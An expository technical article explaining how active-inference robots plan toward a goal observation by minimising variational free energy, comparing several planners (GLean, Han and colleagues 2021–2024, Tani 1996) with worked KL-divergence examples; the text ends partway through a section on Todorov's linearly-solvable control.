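# Goal-directed behaviour from active inference: planning by minimising free energy towards a desired observation

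## Goals, habits and variational free energy

Active inference is the theory in computational neuroscience that perception and action both serve to reduce the same quantity, variational free energy. Karl Friston and co-workers developed it as an account of the brain. Roboticists, including Jun Tani's group at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), have since turned it into a planning method. The agent receives a goal observation, which is the sensory input it should end up with, such as the view from a certain place. It treats that observation as if it were data, infers which intention would best explain it, and acts on that intention.

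In *Habits and goals in synergy*, Han, Li and colleagues (2023) put a simulated ball-shaped robot at the foot of a T-shaped maze with an exit at the end of each arm. The robot saw through a 360-degree colour camera with 16 by 64 pixels, and at each step it could move a short way in any horizontal direction. It learned by trial and error for 400,000 steps, earning 100 points for leaving by either exit and losing 10 for hitting a wall. By the end it left quickly, sometimes by the left exit and sometimes by the right. The experimenters then gave it a picture of the view from one particular spot, such as an exit.

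The robot's training never included a picture of somewhere to go, and its network has no input for one. The usual engineering approach, goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, feeds the goal in as an extra input and rewards the agent during training for reaching whichever goal it has received, which works because the agent gets practice at following goals. This robot has practised only leaving the maze, and while doing so it has learned to predict what its camera will record. It has to use these two abilities to act on the picture.

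### Goals, rewards and habits

Han and colleagues distinguish rewards from goals. A reward is a single number that the agent tries to maximise over time, while a goal is a state to reach, such as a position or a view. The two differ in the maze, where both exits give the same 100 points and are equally far away, so only the picture gives the agent a reason to turn left. Han, Tani and Doya (2021) note in *Goal-Directed Planning by Reinforcement Learning and Active Inference* that one can convert a goal into a reward by rewarding the agent on arrival, but that reinforcement learning has trouble when there are many goals or they keep changing.

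The second distinction, from psychology, is between habitual and goal-directed behaviour. Habitual behaviour is fast and automatic. It responds to the present situation without working out consequences, so it tends to persist after its outcome has lost its value, which is how animal researchers test for habit. Goal-directed behaviour uses knowledge of what leads to what. It is slower, and it changes when the goal changes. OIST's *Simplicity versus adaptability*, a plain-language account of the work, gives the example of someone who has just moved house and absent-mindedly drives back to the old address. Noticing the mistake and working out the new route is goal-directed.

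"Habit" has a slightly special sense in these papers. It means whatever the agent does when nobody has specified a goal, after reward has shaped its behaviour, and it need not be rote. In the 2021 maze, the reward lay in one of two corners, chosen at random and invisible to the robot, and its habit became trying one corner and then the other. The 2023 robot forms its habits before it receives goals, whereas people mostly deliberate first and form habits later. Han and colleagues concede that this order looks controversial, and defend it with the example of a player whose habit is to win every point and who now wants to win by a certain margin.

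### Intentions as hidden causes

The robot's world model is a generative model, which means that it predicts observations from their causes. Here the cause is a small set of numbers called z, the "intention". The name is only a convenient label and doesn't imply that the numbers amount to a wish. In the 2023 robot, z has two numbers per time step, while one camera image has 3,072. z is a latent variable, which means that no sensor records it and no one supplies it, so its value has to be inferred.

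At each step, a recurrent neural network (one that carries a memory of earlier steps) combines z with that memory. One part of the system uses the result to predict camera images, and another uses it to produce the movement. The agent can use the picture because both outputs depend on z. If it can find an intention under which the predicted view matches the picture, that intention also produces the movement.

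Before any goal arrives, some intentions are more probable than others. These probabilities form the prior, p(z). In the 2023 robot the prior is a fixed bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The later version, by Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, has a network compute the prior's mean and spread from what the robot has seen so far, so that habit can depend on circumstances. Either way the prior contains nothing about a goal, and drawing an intention from it yields habitual behaviour. The posterior is the distribution over the same intentions once a further observation x comes into account. When x is the goal observation, acting on the posterior yields goal-directed behaviour. Bayes' rule connects the two:

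p(z | x) = p(x | z) p(z) / p(x)

In an invented example, z has only two values, "left" and "right", each with prior probability 0.5. Under the model, the picture of the left exit has probability 0.95 if z is "left" and 0.05 if z is "right". The evidence p(x), the overall probability of the picture, is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5, and the posterior probability of "left" is 0.95.

When intentions are continuous and a neural network links them to x, p(x) is an integral over every possible intention, and there is no formula for its value. Variational methods avoid computing it by approximating the true posterior with a distribution q(z) from a simple family, here Gaussians. They adjust the mean and spread of q(z) until it is as close as possible to the true posterior, which requires a measure of closeness.

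### KL divergence

The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. It is the average, over intentions drawn from q, of how much more probable q makes them than p does, on a logarithmic scale:

KL(q ‖ p) = E(ln q(z) − ln p(z))

where E stands for the average under q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. For two Gaussians it has an exact form. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and q has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

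KL(q ‖ p) = ln(s / σ) + ((μ − m)² + σ²) / (2s²) − 1/2

and for an intention of several independent numbers one adds up the results.

If the prior p has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and q has the same standard deviation, the divergence is 0.5 when their means differ by one unit and 2 when they differ by two, because it grows with the square of the difference. If q instead has the same mean as p but half the standard deviation, the divergence is about 0.32, so greater certainty is penalised even when the mean stays the same. The divergence is also asymmetric. Swapping these last two distributions, so that q is the wide one and p the narrow one, raises it to about 0.81. The divergence is therefore a penalty for departing from p in particular, not a distance between the two distributions.

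### Free energy as a bound

The quantity to make small is the divergence of q from the true posterior. Substituting Bayes' rule into the definition gives

KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | x)) = E(ln q(z) − ln p(x | z) − ln p(z)) + ln p(x)

where ln p(x) stands outside the average because it does not depend on z. The averaged part is the variational free energy, F. Rearranging,

F = −ln p(x) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | x))

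A KL divergence is never negative, so the free energy F is an upper bound on −ln p(x), the negative log evidence, which measures how improbable the observation is under the model. The two are equal only when q is the true posterior. With the model held fixed, adjusting q to lower F therefore brings q closer to the true posterior, without having to compute p(x), which is intractable.

Grouping the terms of F another way shows what the agent trades off:

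F = −E(ln p(x | z)) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first part is the accuracy term, which, despite its name, is large when the prediction is bad. The second is the complexity term, the divergence of the posterior from the prior. Here it measures how far the goal-directed intention has moved from habit. The results for three choices of q in the two-valued example are as follows.

| Probability q gives to "left" | Accuracy term | Complexity term | Free energy |
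|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the prior unchanged) | 1.52 | 0 | 1.52 |
| 0.95 (the true posterior) | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 1 (complete certainty) | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Complete certainty fits the picture best but does not minimise free energy, because the last step away from the prior adds more free energy than the better fit removes. The minimum is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, which is the lower bound given by the derivation.

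In practice, programmers multiply the complexity term by a weight, usually written beta, which Han and colleagues set to 0.1 in the 2024 robot. With a weight below 1, the total can fall below −ln p(x), so it is no longer strictly an upper bound, and the best q follows the observation more closely than Bayes' rule would allow. Han and colleagues still call this q the posterior, which is harmless as long as one remembers that the weight is a design choice.

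### The free energy principle

This algebra is also used outside neuroscience. Machine-learning researchers call −F the evidence lower bound and use it to train image models called variational autoencoders. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025) states that −F is this bound and applies the same scheme to another kind of planner. Friston's free energy principle is a much larger claim than the algebra described here.

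Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, start from the question "if things exist, what must they do?" They define a thing as a system that keeps returning to characteristic states and has a statistical boundary, so that its inside and outside affect each other only through the sensory and active states in between. They argue that the internal and active states of any such system will behave as though they were lowering free energy, so one can read the inside as inferring the outside. They compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics and accept that experiments cannot refute it, because it is mathematics. An experiment could still refute a particular generative model proposed for a specific creature or machine.

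Critics have challenged the principle on that point. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it an unfalsifiable tautology and notes that its proponents agree. Mangalam (2025), in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, criticises the wider idea that brains perform Bayesian inference, arguing that modellers often fit the priors after seeing the data, so they can accommodate almost any result, and that it is unclear how neural tissue would do the computing. Nave, in *A Drive to Survive*, argues that the purposes of living systems go beyond what the principle can capture. Andrews (2021), in *The math is not the territory*, thinks that both admirers and detractors have largely misjudged the principle, and approaches it through the philosophical literature on scientific models.

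The planning method does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. It needs a network that predicts observations, a prior over intentions and a procedure for lowering F, and experiments can test whether the robot then reaches the place in the picture. The robot's success would not support a thesis about everything that exists, any more than a working image generator does.

Mangalam's complaint about convenient priors also applies less to a robot than to a brain, because training fixes the robot's habits before the test goal is set. It still applies to some extent, because Han and colleagues chose the 2023 weights by searching over candidate values, and in 2024 they hand-tuned the scaling for a second type of goal, in which the robot should see more or less of some colour. This freedom to adjust settings matters more when the model has to explain the behaviour of real animals.

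### What the robot has seen and what it should see

Free energy is always the free energy of some observation, and the formula is indifferent to where the observation comes from. In perception, x is what the camera recorded. The agent adjusts q to find the intention that best accounts for it, and during training it adjusts the network's connections too, so that later predictions improve. In planning, the connections stay fixed and the goal observation takes the place of the future camera image. Han and colleagues set the two sums out side by side in 2021, and they share the same ingredients: a KL divergence from the prior and the log probability of an image. (Their summary refers once to "expected free energy", but that is the name of a different quantity, which other active-inference work uses to score plans.)

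The robot substitutes the desired view only for a future observation. The present camera image stays in the planning sum as genuine data, because a plan must begin from where the robot really is. If the robot replaced the present view too, it would misperceive its position and see no reason to move. It therefore treats the goal as data without believing it, and infers which intention is probable now, supposing that the desired view comes later. Acting on that intention may make the supposition true. Mangalam, a critic of the theory, states its general form: perception changes predictions to fit the input, and action changes the input to fit the predictions.

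The 2024 robot's training explains why it can plan towards a picture even though it has never followed one before. The learning procedure takes two views from the same run out of memory and fits an intention that accounts for both, in effect explaining how the robot got from the earlier view to the later one. Planning poses the same problem, except that the later view is a goal the robot has not yet reached.

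The procedure returns an intention whatever the picture shows, but that intention can fail in two ways. If the world model predicts badly, the intention leads to the right view only in the model's forecast. If the picture shows a place that the robot's habits never visit, even the best intention may fit the picture poorly, and the robot will end up somewhere else. Han and colleagues list the second failure as a limitation of their framework. Their example is a player who has to lose on purpose to a weaker opponent and gets little use from habits built for winning. They suggest that such an agent would need further learning or a slower search over raw movements.

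## How a desired observation becomes a plan

The 2024 robot's computation is the easiest to follow from start to finish because the robot infers a single intention at each step. That intention consists of four numbers, and the robot plans by choosing a mean and a spread for each, which makes eight values in total.

To train its networks before planning, the robot moves about the maze and stores its experience in runs of up to 60 steps. After every five steps, a program draws 60 of these runs from memory and adjusts all the networks together. For each intention, the program takes two views from the same run, choosing the later one at random. One network computes the intention's mean and spread from the two images, and a second, the decoder, learns to rebuild both images from the intention alone. The same update trains the policy network, which turns an intention into a movement. Han and colleagues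 train this network with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and add its loss to the free energy, so the same intention has to serve for both prediction and movement.

For the tests with new goals, the experimenters then freeze every weight, so only the eight values can move. The planner looks for the setting that gives the lowest value of

F = −ln p(view now = camera image | z) − ln p(view later = goal image | z) + β KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

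The robot tries out different intentions and decodes each one into a present view and a later view. It scores each intention by comparing the present view with the camera image and the later view with the goal image, then adds a penalty for departing from habit. The policy network turns the best intention found into a movement. The robot makes that one movement, takes a new image and repeats the search from its new position. A slightly wrong plan does little harm, because the robot replaces it one step later.

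When the goal is new, the robot acts only on the goal-directed intention. In the habit-formation experiments, it acts on an average of the habitual and goal-directed intentions, weighted towards the more precise one.

### Why the current view stays in the sum

The 2024 policy network receives only the four numbers of the intention, so they have to encode both where the robot is and where it should end up. If the goal is the view from the left exit, the robot should move forwards at the foot of the T and left at the junction. An intention fitted to the goal picture alone could belong to either place. The first term of F rules out intentions whose predicted present view doesn't match the camera image, and the prior, which depends on recent views, also helps.

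The earlier robots track their position in the memory of a recurrent network, so the current image is used to update that memory. The 2021 planner first re-infers the intention from the previous step, choosing it so that the network correctly predicts the current camera image, and then predicts the future. In the 2023 work, the current image directly constrains the first intention of the plan.

### Three ways to write the objective

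The planners differ mainly in how they get from the present to the goal observation, and in what they assume about when the robot will arrive.

Matsumoto and Tani (2020), in *Goal-Directed Planning for Habituated Agents by Active Inference*, compare prediction with observation at just two moments, the first step and the last. Their method, GLean (short for "goal-directed latent variable inference"), assigns an intention to every step of the plan and unrolls the network from start to finish. With the averages under q left out, and the sign turned round so that lower is better, the objective is

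F = −ln p(x₁ = start) − ln p(x_T = goal) + Σ KL(q(z_t) ‖ p(z_t)), summed over t = 1 to T

Each step's prior depends on the intentions before it, and each KL term is weighted. For a simulated robot arm, T was 80, so the sum has two accuracy terms and 80 complexity terms. No term specifies what should happen between the start and the goal, so the movement there comes from the learned prior and resembles the movements the network was trained on.

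GLean predicts the arm's joint angles along with everything else, and a conventional controller, rather than a policy network, turns these into motor commands. Han and colleagues object that this requires training on recorded joint movements and a known way of converting a desired position into torques, which is often unavailable outside the laboratory. GLean also fixes the arrival time beforehand, so an agent that arrives early has to stay still until step T. Matsumoto and Tani computed each plan in full before the arm moved, and left planning during movement to future work.

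In their 2021 paper, Han and colleagues drop the fixed arrival time. At time t their planner unrolls the network eight steps ahead and compares the goal picture with the predicted view at every one of them:

F = KL(q(z_{t−1}) ‖ p(z_{t−1})) − ln p(x_t = camera image) + Σ [KL(q(z_{t+k}) ‖ p(z_{t+k})) − c_k ln p(x_{t+k+1} = goal)], summed over k = 0 to 7

The first two terms are the backward step that anchors the plan in the present. The new weights c lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the planner adjusts them together with the intentions. They are needed because the robot doesn't know how many steps reaching the goal will take. If every predicted view had to resemble the goal equally, a good route would score badly because the views along the way don't look like the goal.

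The 2023 preprint keeps this scheme and looks 16 steps ahead. Its network predicts each view twice, once from the step before (written p₊ below) and once from the step itself, and the objective scores both predictions:

F = −β_x ln p(x_t = camera image) − Σ c_k [ln p₊(x_{t+k} = goal) + β_x ln p(x_{t+k} = goal)] + β_z Σ KL(q(z_{t+k}) ‖ p(z_{t+k})), summed over k = 1 to 16

with β_x = 0.1 and β_z = 100. Han and colleagues print the log-likelihoods in this formula without minus signs. Since the planner minimises the sum, a good match would then count against a plan, so the signs have to be as above.

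Han and colleagues describe c as the probability of reaching the goal at each step, which is reasonable but not exact. For any given sequence of predicted views, the goal error is smallest when all the weight is on the step that best matches the goal, so adjusting c amounts to searching for that step. A full Bayesian treatment would also give the arrival time a prior and add a KL divergence for departing from it, but neither objective has such a term. The 2021 planner instead favours short routes by a separate rule. It computes 16 candidate plans, discards the half with the higher free energy, and chooses the remaining plan with the earliest expected arrival. For example, a plan with weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 on the third, fourth and fifth steps would have an expected arrival of 0.3 + 2.8 + 1.0 = 4.1 steps.

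The 2024 objective, given at the start, does not unroll predictions step by step. In training, the "later" image comes from anywhere in the rest of the run, so the decoder learns to predict a view the robot will have at some point, but not when. With no fixed horizon, the 2024 planner can match a goal image from the far end of the maze in one prediction, whereas the 2021 planner cannot predict arrival at a place more than eight steps away. But the 2024 planner produces no intermediate views, so nobody can inspect the route in advance, and the robot has to rely on the policy network and constant replanning to find its way. That seems reasonable in a small maze where habit already leads to both exits. It seems riskier in a task where the middle of the movement matters, such as gripping a block before carrying it, and nobody has tried the 2024 version on such a task.

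| Planner | Intentions inferred together | Arrival time | Search | Replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matsumoto and Tani, 2020 | one per step of the whole plan | fixed beforehand | gradient, 500 or 1,000 rounds | none |
| Han and colleagues, 2021 | 9 | inferred, up to 8 steps ahead | gradient, 16 plans, 1,000 rounds | every step |
| Han and colleagues, 2023 | 17 | inferred, up to 16 steps ahead | gradient, 32 plans, 100 rounds | every step |
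| Han and colleagues, 2024 | 1 | left open | cross-entropy method, 256 candidates, at most 16 generations | every step |

### Finding the minimum

The invented two-exit example from before shows what the search is meant to find. Suppose the robot's habit now gives the intention "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" a probability of 0.1. The experimenter gives the robot the view from the right exit. Under the model, that view has a probability of 0.05 if the intention is "left" and 0.95 if it is "right". With a complexity weight of 1, three possible answers score as follows.

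| Distribution over intentions | Accuracy term | Complexity term | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure habit (0.1 on "right") | 2.70 | 0 | 2.70 |
| Certain "right" | 0.05 | 2.30 | 2.35 |
| Bayes' rule (0.68 on "right") | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.97 |

As before, free energy is lowest between habit (0.1) and certainty (1), at the value given by Bayes' rule: 0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.68.

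The same result is easier to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "right" divided by that of "left". Habit contributes ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 and the picture contributes ln(0.95/0.05) = +2.94. The sum is 0.75, which corresponds to a probability of 0.68. Gradient descent reaches the same number without using this formula. The slope of F with respect to the probability of "right" is the current log-odds minus 0.75. At pure habit the slope is −2.94, so shifting probability towards "right" lowers F steeply. The slope then flattens, reaching zero at 0.68.

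A robot that drew its intention at random from this distribution would still turn left about one time in three, even when given a picture of the right-hand exit. Camera images usually shift the odds more than this. If the log-probability of each of the 3,072 values in a T-maze image were just 0.01 higher under "right" than under "left", the picture would contribute about 31 to the log-odds instead of 2.94. How much habit still matters then depends on the complexity weight.

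With real networks, the planner cannot list the intentions in a table, so it uses gradient descent. It passes the prediction error backwards through the frozen network to compute how F would change with each mean and spread, then adjusts them all slightly to reduce F. Training a network uses the same backward pass to change the weights. In Matsumoto and Tani's network, training also fits a separate set of intentions for each training sequence, along with the weights. To plan, the program resets the intentions and fits them again with the weights fixed.

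The 2021 and 2023 planners simplify the descent by computing their predictions from the mean of each intention, without random sampling. Han and colleagues do this so that chance doesn't affect the comparison between plans. As a result, the spread appears only in the complexity term, which is lowest when the spread equals that of the prior. The search therefore determines only the means, and the spreads return to their habitual values. The spread matters more in the 2024 robot, where it determines how much weight the goal gets against habit and when the search may stop.

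Gradient descent can get stuck on a poor plan. The planners use Gaussian distributions, which have a single peak, so an intention cannot be split between a "left" and a "right" region as it is in the table above. If the search starts on the wrong side, every small change may make the plan worse, even though a much better plan exists further away. All the gradient planners therefore start from several random points. The 2023 version optimises 32 plans in parallel for 100 rounds and acts on the one with the lowest loss.

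The cross-entropy method, which the 2024 robot uses, needs no gradients. It scores 256 candidate settings, keeps the 32 with the lowest free energy and generates the next 256 from them. It stops after 16 generations, or sooner if the average of the habitual and goal-directed intentions is precise enough (a mean standard deviation below 0.05). One movement therefore takes at most 4,096 evaluations. The 2021 planner makes 16,000, each with a forward and a backward pass along the unrolled plan, and the 2023 planner makes 3,200.

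Han and colleagues chose the method because it is efficient for so few numbers, and say that gradient descent would work as well. The method's advantage should shrink as the intention includes more values. Scattering candidates covers a space of eight values well enough, but the 2023 plan already has 34 means, and there a gradient is more useful because it shows how to adjust all of them at once.

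### Goals that are not whole pictures

The planner uses the goal only to compute an error, so anything that yields an error can serve as a goal. For images, the networks treat each colour value as the probability of a bright dot. If the goal value is g and the prediction is x, the error is −g ln x − (1 − g) ln(1 − x). If the goal value is 1, the error is 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and 2.30 for a prediction of 0.1. The accuracy term is the sum of these errors over the image.

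The error between the predicted and desired observations is a sum, so the experimenter can leave parts of it out. For example, masking all but one patch of the goal image makes the goal apply only to that patch. Matsumoto and Tani do the equivalent with their robot arm. The starting observation has 17 numbers: eight joint angles, and three coordinates each for the gripper and two blocks. The goal specifies only the nine coordinates, so the planner has to find joint angles that put the gripper and the blocks there.

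A colour can be a goal too. For "see more red", Han and colleagues replace the error on the future view with a count of the predicted values that lie within 0.25 of the target colour. They publish it as a score to raise, so a planner that minimises needs it with the opposite sign:

loss for seeing more of a colour = −5 × (number of matching values)

loss for avoiding a colour = +100 × (number of matching values)

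The count covers the red, green and blue values separately, so it is a rather rough measure. If the target is pure red, a black pixel already matches on two of the three values, green and blue. The hand-tuned factors are 5 and 100.

This loss is a count that changes only when a value crosses the threshold, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent would have no direction to follow. The flat stretches matter less to the cross-entropy method, which only has to rank candidates. In 2023, when the planner still used gradients, Han and colleagues used a smooth version in which each value contributed more the closer it came to the target. They made the curve ten times narrower for avoiding a colour than for seeking it. They also set every weight c to 1, because the goal of seeing red applies to the whole journey, not just its end.

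Han and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage over goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. An all-red image would be a poor input for such a system, because no spot in the maze looks like that. This flexibility may also justify the slow search. The 2024 robot already has a network that computes an intention from a present and a later image. One could give that network the goal picture directly, but it has no input for a goal such as "less blue".

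The Bayesian interpretation is weaker here, because a count of red values is not the log-probability of any observation and −F no longer bounds the evidence for one. One can repair this by imagining a yes-or-no observation, "the goal is satisfied", whose log-probability is the negative of the loss up to a constant. The planner then infers the intention that best explains a "yes". *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* offers a more general repair, in which the goal is a probability distribution over states. The robot minimises an information-theoretic measure of the mismatch between where it expects to be and where it should be, and several common planning objectives are special cases of this.

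### Planning as inference

The idea of assuming a successful outcome and reasoning back to its causes is older than active inference. Botvinick and Toussaint (2012), in *Planning as inference*, trace its beginnings in artificial intelligence to the 1980s. *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (Attias, 2003) treats actions as hidden variables with prior probabilities, inside a model of how actions change states. The agent plans by computing the posterior over actions, given that it reaches the goal state within a specified number of steps. GLean, the robots' method, is nearly the same, but with intentions in place of actions and a goal observation in place of the goal state. It also needs the number of steps fixed in advance. Attias worked with discrete actions and states, and the robots mostly add learning, since they acquire both the model and the prior from experience.

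Botvinick and Toussaint apply the idea to reward, with an agent that assumes its actions will bring reward and then looks for the policy that makes this assumption most plausible. In one implementation, forward messages from the present carry the probability of reaching each state, and backward messages from the reward carry the probability of having passed through each state on the way to it. The agent combines the two to improve its policy and repeats the process until the policy stops changing. Some versions treat the time of the reward as a random variable, which formalises what the weights c do. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (2025) still describes control as inference in these terms, as building a generative model of actions or trajectories, conditioning it on the goal, and reading the policy off the posterior.

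The approach appeals to psychologists because it treats planning as inference rather than as a special faculty. Theories of vision already hold that the brain infers the causes of an image by running a generative model in reverse, and Botvinick and Toussaint cited Friston's work as the clearest case of applying one set of ideas to both vision and planning. They acknowledged that the work up to then was mostly theoretical. They also noted that people cannot evaluate every possible course of action and so rely on shortcuts, and suggested that approximate inference from a limited number of samples might explain some of these.

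Reasoning back from success can mislead a planner when luck is involved. In Attias's scheme the agent infers only its own actions, and chance remains in the model of how states change, so an action that succeeds only by luck gets little weight. The robots' intention, by contrast, stands for whatever varies from one run to the next, including things the robot doesn't control. If the goal were behind a door that sometimes opens by itself, the planner could lower its free energy by inferring an intention under which the door opens, and the robot could then walk up to a closed door. The complexity term would discourage this only to the extent that the door rarely opens. Han and colleagues' mazes contain no moving doors or other visible chance events, so their experiments don't test this weakness.

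### Tani's robot of 1996

The practical side of the method goes back to a mobile robot called Yamabico. Tani (1996), in *Model-Based Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation from the Dynamical Systems Perspective*, specified the robot's goal as the sensory input it would receive at the target place, as the later work does. The robot had no map and no information about its coordinates. A laser range finder measured distances in 24 directions, and a fixed controller steered towards open space. The robot only had to choose whether to stay on course or turn towards a new opening when one appeared.

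The robot first wandered, making random decisions and recording each one along with what it sensed afterwards. From 193 such steps, a small recurrent network learned to predict the next sensory input from the current input and decision. Such a network is a forward model, which predicts the consequences of commands. Before planning, the robot had to work out its location, since many places gave similar sensor readings. It drove around until the network's predictions matched its sensory input, which took about five branching points on average. Then it stopped, disconnected its sensors from the network and fed the predictions back in as input, so that the network simulated a journey.

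Tani's cost function had three parts. The first measured the mismatch between the goal input and the prediction at the last step, the second measured the distance travelled, and the third pushed each decision towards a clear yes or no. The program passed the error back through the simulated journey to the decisions and adjusted them. It also recomputed the cost for every journey length up to 15 branching points and kept the one with the lowest cost, which is a cruder version of the weights c.

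Simple descent got stuck here too. Tani therefore made the search move like a body whose friction periodically turns negative, so that it alternates between settling into a plan and breaking out of it chaotically. He acknowledged that trying decisions at random would have worked perfectly for a problem of this size, but argued that chaotic search was more likely to work for larger ones.

By 1996, Tani's planner already had the goal observation, the frozen model and the backward pass. It had no intention variable and no prior, so it searched the commands directly, and only the distance term favoured one route over another with the same endpoint. According to Matsumoto and Tani, later models searched the network's internal variables instead. A 2009 model by Arie and colleagues inferred the network's initial state, a later one by Jung and colleagues made that state a random variable, and GLean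 placed a random variable with a learned prior at every step.

Matsumoto and Tani argue that the prior is what makes planning workable for a body with many joints. A forward model is reliable only for the kinds of movement it was trained on, and a robot arm can combine its joint angles in vastly more ways than any training set covers. A search over raw commands can try combinations outside the training set and find a sequence that the model wrongly predicts will reach the goal. GLean can still make this mistake, but movements unlike any in its training are improbable under the prior, so they raise the complexity term in the free energy it minimises.

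## What the complexity term does to the plan

Matsumoto and Tani rely on the complexity term to keep plans close to familiar movements. How close it keeps them follows from the free energy itself. With x standing for everything the plan has to match, the present camera image as well as the goal, the planner minimises

F = −E(ln p(x | z)) + β KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

If q may take any shape, the distribution with the lowest F is

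q*(z) = p(z) p(x | z)^(1/β) / C

where C is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Dividing F by β and writing out the KL divergence gives

F / β = E(ln q(z) − ln p(z) − (1/β) ln p(x | z)) = KL(q(z) ‖ q*(z)) − ln C

C does not depend on q, so F is lowest when the remaining divergence is zero, which happens only when q equals q*.

The best q is therefore the habit prior multiplied by a power of the goal likelihood. With β = 1, this is Bayes' rule. With β = 0.1, the value in the 2024 robot, the exponent is 10, so the goal counts as much as ten separate observations of the same picture. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the best-fitting intention that the prior allows. As β grows, the likelihood term flattens and q approaches the prior.

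In the two-exit example where habit gives "right" a probability of only 0.1, the log-odds of "right" are −2.20 + 2.94/β. At β = 0.1, the robot is almost certain to turn right. At β = 4, the probability of turning right is 0.19, so the robot would turn left about four times in five despite having the picture of the right exit. The two exits are equally likely at β = 1.34.

The robots' planners only approximate q*, because their Gaussians have a single peak and q* may have several.

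### A plan between habit and goal

An invented example with a single continuous intention shows the trade-off in more detail. Habit has mean 0 and variance 1. The goal error, −ln p(x | z) up to a constant, is (z − 2)² / 0.5, so the goal alone would put the intention at 2. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood to the power 1/β gives another Gaussian, with

mean = 8 / (4 + β) and variance = β / (4 + β)

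| Complexity weight β | Planned mean | Variance | Average goal error | KL divergence from habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 3.27 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.60 |
| 36 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 8.28 | 0.02 |

Pure habit has an average goal error of 10. At β = 36, a divergence of only 0.02 from habit reduces this error by 1.72. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 reduces the error by another 0.67 and adds 1.59 to the divergence. The goal therefore still influences the plan when the complexity term has a heavy weight, but not enough for the plan to reach it.

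The confidence of the habit affects the plan as much as the weight β does. If the prior's variance is s² instead of 1, the planned mean is 8 / (4 + β/s²), which depends only on the ratio of β to s². With β = 1, reducing the variance from 1 to 0.1 lowers the mean from 1.60 to 0.57. Cutting β to 0.1 would restore it to 1.60. The 2024 robot's prior can narrow with practice, which affects its plans in the same way as raising β.

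For the same reason, the weights in different papers are hard to compare. Han and colleagues used 100 in 2023 with a prior whose standard deviation is always 1, so moving the mean of one intention by one unit adds 100 × 0.5 = 50 to the free energy. The 2024 weight of 0.1 is a thousand times smaller, but if practice has narrowed the prior to a standard deviation of 0.05, and q is equally narrow, the same shift gives a divergence of 200 and adds 20. The size of the accuracy term also differs, since an error summed over thousands of colour values can outweigh a penalty that would dominate for a robot arm with 17 numbers.

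In the habit-formation experiments of 2024, habit also enters twice. The robot acts on the precision-weighted average of its two intentions, which Han and colleagues compare to Bayes' rule because it multiplies the two densities. The goal-directed density already contains the prior, so the product contains the prior squared. In the invented example with β = 1, averaging moves the mean from 1.60 to 1.33, or from 0.57 to 0.33 with the confident habit. A confident habit can also end the search early. If the prior alone is narrower than the stopping threshold of 0.05, the robot stops after the first generation of candidates, whether or not it has found a good match for the goal.

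### Rare intentions and impossible ones

The planners compute KL(q ‖ p), an average over the intentions in the plan, so the result depends on how probable those intentions are under habit. If the plan puts all its probability on one intention, to which habit gives probability p, the divergence is −ln p. That is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred and 13.8 for one in a million. If habit gives the intention zero probability, the divergence is infinite, and no goal can outweigh it at any positive β.

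Rare intentions are penalised, but the penalty grows slowly. Each tenfold drop in probability adds 2.3 to the divergence, or 0.23 to the free energy when β is 0.1. A better match to a picture with 3,072 colour values can easily outweigh that. Gaussian priors also rule nothing out completely, because their probability density is never zero. Even when two Gaussians of equal width are ten standard deviations apart, the divergence is only 50.

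The opposite divergence, KL(p ‖ q), would produce very different plans. Suppose a robot habitually goes left and right equally often, and its plan is certain to go right. KL(p ‖ q) is infinite, because the plan rules out going left, which the robot often does by habit. KL(q ‖ p) is only 0.69. Because the planners use KL(q ‖ p), a robot can commit to one of its habitual options and drop the others with little penalty, but it incurs a large penalty for doing things it hardly ever does by habit.

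### Keeping to what the policy can carry out

Like the world model, the policy network becomes unreliable outside its training, because it has learned which movements to make only for the kinds of intention that occurred there. It still produces a movement for an intention far outside that range, but training has done nothing to make that movement sensible. The complexity term raises the free energy of such intentions and so concentrates the search in the range where both networks were trained.

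Han and colleagues illustrate this with someone who needs a battery. There are practically infinite ways to buy one, but a person who passes a supermarket on the way home can save effort by stopping there. Similarly, someone who has to move a mug will normally pick it up with the usual grip without considering the other grips that would work.

The small size of the intention explains only part of this narrowing. The 2023 planner searches over 17 intentions of two numbers each, but the robot's movements also have two numbers each, so searching over 17 raw movements would involve the same number of values. Matsumoto and Tani's network uses six random numbers per time step for a simulated arm with eight joints, a reduction of only a quarter. In both cases, most of the narrowing must come from the learned link between intentions and movements and from the prior over intentions. The 2024 robot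 has substantially fewer values to choose, because one intention of four numbers represents the whole remaining journey.

### The price of leaving a default policy

In control theory, the same penalty appears without any habits or intentions. Todorov (2006), in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, considered an agent that directly chooses the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. If the agent does nothing, the system follows its passive dynamics, such as a random walk. Each step costs

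cost of being in the present state + KL(chosen probabilities ‖ passive probabilities)

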